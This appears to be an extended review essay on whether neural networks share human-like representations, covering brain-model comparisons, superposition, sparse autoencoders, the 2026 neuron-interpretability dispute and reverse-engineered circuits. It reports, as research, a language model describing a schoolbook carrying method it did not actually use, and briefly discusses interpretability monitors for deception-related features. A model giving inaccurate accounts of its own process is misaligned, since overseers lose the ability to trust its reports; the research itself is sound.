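A single score cannot show what networks agree about. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 12 pictures of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects and broke the similarities between pictures in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. They matched each dimension with one in every other model and used the squared cosine to measure how similarly the two scored the pictures. If two dimensions score a cat, a dog and a bus as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0), their match is 0.9. If the scores are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), it is 0.25. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other models, corrected for chance.

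Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically matched at 0.84. People looked at the highest-scoring pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions. They saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by meaning, or by meaning and appearance together. This supports the idea that different networks converge on something like human categories.

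But the shared dimensions are only part of each network. Removing a model-specific dimension disturbed a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Larger or more accurate models did not have more universal dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with Huh and colleagues' argument about size. Mahner and colleagues found that no single design choice explained universality, but the training objective mattered in one controlled set of 25 networks with the same architecture and training pictures. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks or tasks such as removing noise.

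Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76) and the activity of neurons in macaque monkeys (r = 0.74). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted both better than the other half did. Retraining nine models on human-like similarity judgments raised universality in eight of them.

Mahner and colleagues found almost no universality in untrained networks, but they defined universality by comparison with trained models. Usama and Chang compared untrained networks with one another. Both results can hold because untrained networks can resemble one another closely without resembling trained ones.

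### Predicting neurons from models, and models from neurons

Comparisons with monkeys mostly use the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then estimate each neuron's response r from the activations a₁, a₂ and so on of the network's units:

r ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

They fit the weights w and the constant b on some of the pictures and test the formula on the rest. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's response that the formula explains, after correcting for noise in the recordings. This is forward prediction. Good networks score about 50%, though they were not trained on any neural data.

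That result is impressive, but the test is lenient because the fitting can pick out whatever units help and ignore the others. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that nine different architectures all did well after training and fitting, so a good score is weak evidence that a particular design is right. Some units, like some areas of the human brain, respond mainly to one category, such as faces. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain areas that prefer the same category.

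The reverse test predicts each of the network's units from the neurons. If the neurons track only an object's shape, while four of the network's ten units track shape and six track the background, the network predicts the neurons perfectly but the neurons predict only the four shape units. The forward score is then 100% and the average reverse score is 40%.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) carried out this test in *Reverse Predictivity*, using IT responses to 1,320 images. Networks that explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, however, both directions worked equally well. The electrodes record only a small sample of neurons and may have missed the relevant ones, but a similar sample was enough to predict another monkey's neurons, so it should also have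 been enough to predict a network that represented pictures as a monkey does.

The model units that could be predicted from neural activity were also more relevant to behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used 288 recording sites in two macaques and found that the best-matched units were more accurate than the worst-matched ones at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the mismatch "a potential striking flaw" in AI models. It is a flaw in them as models of the brain, but a unit with no counterpart in a monkey may still be useful for the network's task.

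Training can reduce the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, added a term to a network's loss that concentrated the variation in its activations into fewer dimensions. Reverse prediction rose from 12% to 29%. They describe the drop in forward prediction as modest, but their figures imply that it fell from at least 50% to about 33%. These values follow from their combined score, the harmonic mean 2FR/(F + R) of the forward score F and the reverse score R, which rose from about 20% to 31%. A higher reverse score also does not necessarily mean a closer match. In the toy example, deleting the six background units would raise the reverse score from 40% to 100% without adding anything that the network shares with the brain.

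Other results are more favourable to convergence. In an early MIT memo, Arend, Han and colleagues reported many one-to-one matches between single units and single neurons, with stronger matches in networks that recognised objects better. This is compatible with the reverse test, because a network can have units that match many neurons and still have many other units that match none. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) allows only the kinds of mapping that relate one animal's responses to another's. It finds no inherent trade-off between predicting neurons well and identifying models with the right mechanism, so a stricter test does not have to reject every successful network.

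Better models tend to be more brain-like, but some of the more accurate ImageNet classifiers predict IT less well than their predecessors. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predict neurons' responses less well when a monkey is performing a task than when it is only looking, especially in the later part of the response. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists are divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

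### Possible causes of the agreement

Huh and colleagues attribute convergence to reality, but the networks in these studies also have human choices in common. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the tasks. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. The omitted leads show how shared data can make models agree closely on something false about the world. If all writers leave out the same expected details, every language model will learn the lower PMI of 0.51. The theorem about natural latents does not remove this problem, because it applies to systems that make the same predictions about the same observations, and here people selected the observations.

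The macaque data are the best evidence against a purely human explanation, since no macaque has learned from captions or ImageNet labels. But macaques have eyes and brains much like ours, and they looked at pictures of objects that people had chosen and named. A match between models and macaques could come from the structure of the world, from what primates have in common, or from the choice of pictures.

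The dimensions that networks share are closer to the human representation than the rest are, but they miss most of the human pattern, at least before any refitting to human judgments. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. An ideal predictor would reach about two thirds. Even a perfect match in similarities would not establish what the dimensions represent, as in the example of the thermometer and the pressure gauge.

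A stronger test of Huh and colleagues' explanation would use networks trained on recordings that nobody had framed or selected, and on tasks of no particular interest to people. Mahner and colleagues recommend testing images with little human relevance as a next step. Their results suggest that the choice of training pictures matters. Among four networks that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects reached 0.102 to 0.106.

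## What single neurons and learned features stand for

The comparisons with people, brains and other networks mostly treat a network's activations as a whole, but researchers can also examine neurons one by one. If a network represented each concept with its own neuron, and its concepts matched human ones, a list of labelled neurons would show what the network represents.

### A neuron for cats and cars

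*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. One of its neurons is active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share a subtle property, researchers used feature visualization, in which gradient steps change an image's pixels until the neuron is as active as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no feature common to all three. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things, as this one does, is called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, their connection could matter in 25 different ways.

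Other neurons in InceptionV1 were much easier to describe. Some respond to curves at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues confirmed this by drawing artificial curves and by rotating photographs until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour started. Others respond to a border with fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these "high-low frequency detectors", but people understand them easily after a few examples, so a feature can be easy to describe even if people had no concept of it before.

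The network also had a neuron that detected cars by their wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was saving neurons this way, which would work as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They called this superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a network must store three features, "cat", "car" and "text", in the activations of two neurons. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and each has its own direction, at 120° to the other two:

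- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- text: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. For a picture of a cat, the activations are (1, 0), and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The −0.5s are interference, caused by the overlap between the directions. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct answer.

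If the picture shows a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the cat and car features each come out at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and the network detects none of them.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur. Let each be present with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), at a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and all three with probability p³, at an error of 3. The average error is

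1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative to superposition is to store two of the three features perfectly and always guess the average for the third. This gives an error of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of pictures that contain a given feature. For features present in 1% of pictures, that error is 0.0099, compared with 0.00015 for superposition. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that, dropping a feature gives the smaller error.

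Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training does find such solutions. Their small network squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually present, it dropped the three least important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

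Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes. The second toy network that rates film reviews shows one of them, since both of its neurons were mixed even though they had only two features to store.

Elhage and colleagues also declined to define a feature as something people understand, because AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has recognised yet. Their preferred working definition was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

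### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If superposition scrambles features across neurons, researchers need a way to unscramble them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations a as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on that cannot be negative. Its loss is

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises the total strength, which encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at a time, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. There are usually many more directions than neurons.

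In the example, a picture of a car has activations of (−0.5, 0.87). Describing them with the two neurons takes a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, ignoring signs. Describing them with a learned direction that points exactly at "car" takes only 1. Given enough pictures that each show only one feature, the three original directions give the lowest loss.

The penalty also removes some ambiguity of the kind found in the disc example, where no learner could tell size and brightness apart from their mixtures. Suppose "cat" and "car" have directions at right angles. The autoencoder could use "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" instead, but a picture of a cat alone would then need a strength of 0.71 in each, for a total of 1.41 rather than 1. Cats and cars usually occur separately, so the unmixed description has a smaller penalty. This argument doesn't apply to the disc, because every disc has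 both a size and a brightness. Sparsity is one candidate for the "further cause" in the argument from objectives, but it would favour any properties that occur rarely and separately, whether or not people have words for them.

The first results were encouraging. *The Story So Far* describes a combination of neurons that represented "God" in a language model with only 512 neurons. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports that the learned features responded to the same thing in different languages and in both images and text, and that the feature for the bridge lay close to others about San Francisco. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a feature changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways, which is evidence that the model uses its features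 as well as tracking things with them.

### Problems with the learned lists

The researcher decides how many features an autoencoder lists. Anthropic calls this a "knob" for resolution. A short list gives a coarse view of the model, and a longer one reveals finer distinctions. As the list grows, a single feature for dogs might split into features for terriers, spaniels and so on. Because the level of detail depends partly on this setting, an autoencoder has no equivalent of Rosch's basic level, and a "dog" feature is weak evidence that the network itself treats dogs as a unit.

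A longer list of features can also make the broader features miss some cases. Suppose a language model represents the word "short" by adding a direction for "begins with S" to a direction for the word's meaning, each with strength 1 and at right angles. Using both directions incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them can reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a special feature for "short" that includes the S, and the general feature stays inactive for that word. David Chanin and colleagues reported this effect in 2024. Labelling the general feature "begins with S" would be right for most words but wrong for "short", and someone who looked only at the feature's strongest examples would not see the exception.

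The copies are also imperfect. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's copy usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoders of that time evidently left out information that mattered to the model's predictions. For a related reason, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* questions whether the method can find a particular feature named in advance. If it can't, a concept missing from the autoencoder's list of features may still be in the network.

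Results on untrained networks are more troubling. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated system that describes features and tests the descriptions gave these features scores similar to those from trained models. This is probably because random layers preserve some information about the words in the text, as with the untrained networks in Usama and Chang's study. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect the input more than anything the network learned. Interventions help distinguish the two, because a random network has no sensible behaviour for a feature to steer.

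### Features that are not separate items

A sparse autoencoder would produce a list of features even if the network's representations were not organised as a list. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a model that stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three could form a triangle like the one for "cat", "car" and "text", with the last two at opposite ends of a line perpendicular to it. A list of five independent directions would leave out the grouping into two games that this arrangement shows.

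Joshua Engels and colleagues found that real language models represent the days of the week as points on a ring, where a day's position identifies it. A person can still name each point, but a description that treated "Tuesday" as a separate item would miss the order of the days.

Hewitt (2026) disputes the assumption that a direction has one meaning in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. On the usual view, adding more of a direction strengthens the same concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing in a negative tone, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found two directions that each steered the model towards one task, but steered it towards an unrelated third task when added together.

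Hewitt searched for these directions on purpose, and the model may never produce them when it processes ordinary text, so they don't show that its own features behave this way. He replies that directions from autoencoders, or from averaging activations, are no more natural, and that nobody has given a definition of "natural" that would exclude his examples. He accepts that some features may be linear. Even so, the result means that a label tested at one strength may be wrong at another.

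### The dispute of October and November 2026

By 2026 most interpretability research had turned from neurons to learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which removes one supposed advantage of training an autoencoder. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons had been understandable all along.

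Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was one of the two people who found the car feature among the dog neurons. He now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. He blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on its design. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he puts the share that were easy to interpret at 99–100%. Smaller versions had broader neurons rather than ones that combined unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

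For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the difference does not measure how much more interpretable networks have become. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

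He explains most of the remaining mixtures as the result of gradual change during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense. This explanation is convincing when somebody has watched the neuron develop, but it is too easy to apply without such a record, because a short chain of associations can connect almost any two things.

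Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, supplies more systematic tests. It uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons ("experts") and leaves the rest idle. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a loss of 1.61, that is a rise to about 1.66, or a fall in the probability of the right word from 0.20 to 0.19. (Bushnaq's warning applies here as well: when the loss is already low, a small rise can undo a good deal of training.)

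Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

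### What a neuron contributes

Part of the disagreement is about where to look for a neuron's meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In a language model, each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Shone and Dunlap put these contributions into words using a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which was developed to find the concepts a model is ready to verbalise.

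Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. In Llama 3.1, for example, one neuron is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but it contributes "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron omits the name.

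Here again, the distinction between tracking and use explains how the same neuron can look mixed in one study and clean in another. But "John" is a word that two unrelated facts share, and few people would call it a concept that covers both a program and an evangelist. The technique also looks for things the model could say, so contributions that match no word would probably be hard to notice with it. Those contributions matter most for finding concepts that people lack.

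In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata's evidence about neurons would not show how the residual stream stores features.

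### More neurons and harder texts

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models, those without experts:

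| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes a group of neurons that is always on. The share kept then rises from 7.8% to about 18%.

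These results are about how many neurons a prediction needs. If a prediction needed 286,000 neurons and each had a perfectly clear label, the network would be opaque only in Burrell's sense. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate. Labels alone cannot explain how large numbers of features combine into a calculation.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that how legible a neuron looks depends on the texts used to test it. The post suggests trying nonsense, sequences with a new pattern that the model must pick up from the prompt, and prompts designed to make a model misbehave. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. There is precedent for the worry. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 by Tolga Bolukbasi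 and colleagues in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. Ordinary text is also where human labels are most likely to fit, because people wrote it about things they have words for.

### Descriptions and boundaries

A neuron that people can describe may still not have the same boundaries as the human concept in its label. The "do it yourself" neuron has an intelligible history and a short description, but no human concept covers both home repairs and the letters "iy". Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. The label "Titanic" fairly summarizes what the neuron mainly responds to, but describes the limits of its response poorly.

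Nearly all the evidence from the 2026 dispute addresses the first question. A high score on that question, such as Goodfire's 95%, is weak evidence about boundaries. Suppose a neuron is active only for Colorado, and its description is "western US states". A test uses 1,000 passages that activate the neuron and 1,000 random ones, of which five mention Utah or Nevada. The description is wrong about only those five, so it scores 99.75%, although it covers a much larger category than the neuron does. Testing the boundary would require many passages about Utah. Tigges and colleagues use a more demanding test, simulating a neuron's activity token by token, but they concentrate on strong activations, where a neuron is most likely to fit its label.

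There is a little evidence on the second question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. This would be expected if neurons respond to roughly the right text but don't separate harmful from harmless exactly where people do, though a trained classifier also has the advantage of combining many activations. Bolik and colleagues found that overlap between autoencoder features hardly reflects typicality, which also suggests a mismatch within categories. A more direct test would compare the activations of neurons labelled "bird" or "furniture" with human typicality ratings, including those for doubtful members such as the telephone.

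The difference between a rough label and an accurate one will matter more as companies put this research to practical use. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. An investigator can use a rough label to decide where to look. But a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "deception" neuron is active also has to handle evasive answers, white lies and fiction correctly, and tests against random text mostly leave those cases out.

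## Reverse-engineered computations

For a few tasks, researchers have worked out most of the steps a network takes to reach its answer, so they can compare its method with the ways people do the same thing. The work is slow, and most of it concerns very small networks or single prompts.

### Addition on a clock

In the most complete example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that adds whole numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. The network is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with one layer and 512 neurons. It receives each number as an arbitrary token, so it has to learn from examples even that 8 comes after 7. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769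 possible pairs.

The trained network works in three steps:

1. It turns each number n into two quantities, cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w is a fixed angle. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. It combines the quantities for the two inputs, a and b, using the identities
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

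To add 8 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, let w be 30°, the angle between neighbouring hours. Then 8 becomes cos 240° = −0.5 and sin 240° = −0.87, and 7 becomes cos 210° = −0.87 and sin 210° = −0.5. The identities give

cos(w(8 + 7)) = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0,
sin(w(8 + 7)) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

Only 3 o'clock has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score almost as high, at 0.87. Adding the scores from a second wave, with w = 150°, widens the gap. The right answer now has a total of 2 and its neighbours have 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, each with a total of 1. The real network used five such waves.

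Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five waves lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines, and the network stayed just as accurate. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

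A person might do the clock sum by adding 8 and 7 to get 15, then subtracting 12. The network does neither step. Its method uses only familiar mathematics, but hardly anyone would use trigonometry to add two whole numbers.

The training history also illustrates the "further cause" from the argument from objectives. The network first memorised its training examples, which was enough for a low training loss. Over about 8,000 more passes through the data, it gradually switched to the wave method while the training loss stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the wave method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, their networks never learned to add new pairs. Other training settings matter too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025)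 cites work in which changing them produced different circuits for the same sums, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that the circuits share.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. They built a substitute for the model's neurons from 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features led to the answer. They then tested such links by changing activations in the original model.

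The model added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum, and the one closest to 92 is 95.

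When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But the features that produced the 95 in that conversation were the same as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn mental arithmetic without such a guide. Someone who relied on the model's account would have concluded that it used the method taught at school.

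The model's actual method is still fairly familiar. The model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have, and a person checking a bill might well estimate the total and then look at the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among these successes. This selection probably favours human-like methods, because researchers have to recognise a computation before they can report it. A computation that uses features nobody can name would be more likely to go unexplained.

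Other language models use a method closer to the clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with the same trigonometric identities as the small network. A helix is shaped like a spiral staircase. A number's height on it increases with the number's size, while its angle repeats at a fixed interval, such as every ten numbers. The paper suggests that this makes the models more accurate than adding sizes directly would, much as people add more accurately with decimal digits than with a slide rule.

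Models may also do something like carrying. *Close enough?* (2026) describes evidence that models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token. In very long sums, their mistakes tend to be off by one, which would happen if noise sometimes pushed an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where each carry causes the next. A person using the school method can solve these sums by repeating the same carrying step.

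*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found wave-like patterns throughout the language models it examined, but in models trained only on addition, whether the patterns appeared depended on how the tokenizer split up the numbers. A model can also arrange concepts in a circle without using a circular method to compute with them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though language models arrange weekdays in a ring that would suit the clock algorithm.

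### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, later known as OthelloGPT, on lists of moves such as "A4" from randomly played games. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board.

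Probes could recover the board from the network's activations, but not easily. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, classified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy. Always guessing the most likely state for that square at that stage of the game gives 62%. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, reached 98.7%, so the network seemed to store the board in its own non-linear form.

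In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

To see why colour was so hard to read, let s be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". Let t be +1 if the player about to move is black and −1 if white. A disc is black when s and t are both +1 or both −1, in other words when s × t = 1. No weighted sum of s and t is high in those two cases and low in the other two, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four right. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply s by t. (The real figure of 75% also covers empty squares, so its agreement with "three out of four" is a coincidence.)

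Interventions confirmed that the network uses this version of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simulated flipping a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules make "mine" and "yours" the natural choice, since whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where, not on their colour. Any human player also thinks in these terms. The apparent mismatch came from the labels the researchers chose, a danger that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg call "projecting our preconceptions".

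Multiplication modulo 113 provides a second example. Researchers who looked for waves like those in the addition network found a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found simple waves by arranging the numbers in a different order. In the smaller case of modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which is the same as 3¹, or 3. As a check, 6 × 4 is 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the numbers are listed in this order, multiplying them amounts to adding their positions on a six-hour clock.

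Not every mismatch will disappear like this, and anyone who tries enough descriptions will eventually find one that a probe can read. That makes the interventions in Othello especially valuable. The board doesn't account for everything OthelloGPT does. In the second half of a game, the model often identified the legal moves before the layer where probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use simpler rules for a crowded board, where most of the remaining squares are legal.

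The basic finding holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that all developed similar representations of the board.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

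F = G m₁m₂ / r².

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the concept of force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to output the force on a planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples to learn this task.

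The network predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly after receiving 1% of the true forces as examples. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind the network's answers using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. It found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple prediction method that was given the masses and positions directly.

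That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. A heavier planet starting from the same place at the same speed would follow practically the same path. Vafa and colleagues compensated by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Someone who knew the law would need only one. If the force is 9 units at a distance of 2, it must be 9 × (2/3)² = 4 units at a distance of 3. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose movements do reveal both masses, and got another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

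Large language models also did poorly on a small version of the test. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law, so the problem was that they didn't recognise where it applied. More recent models may do better.

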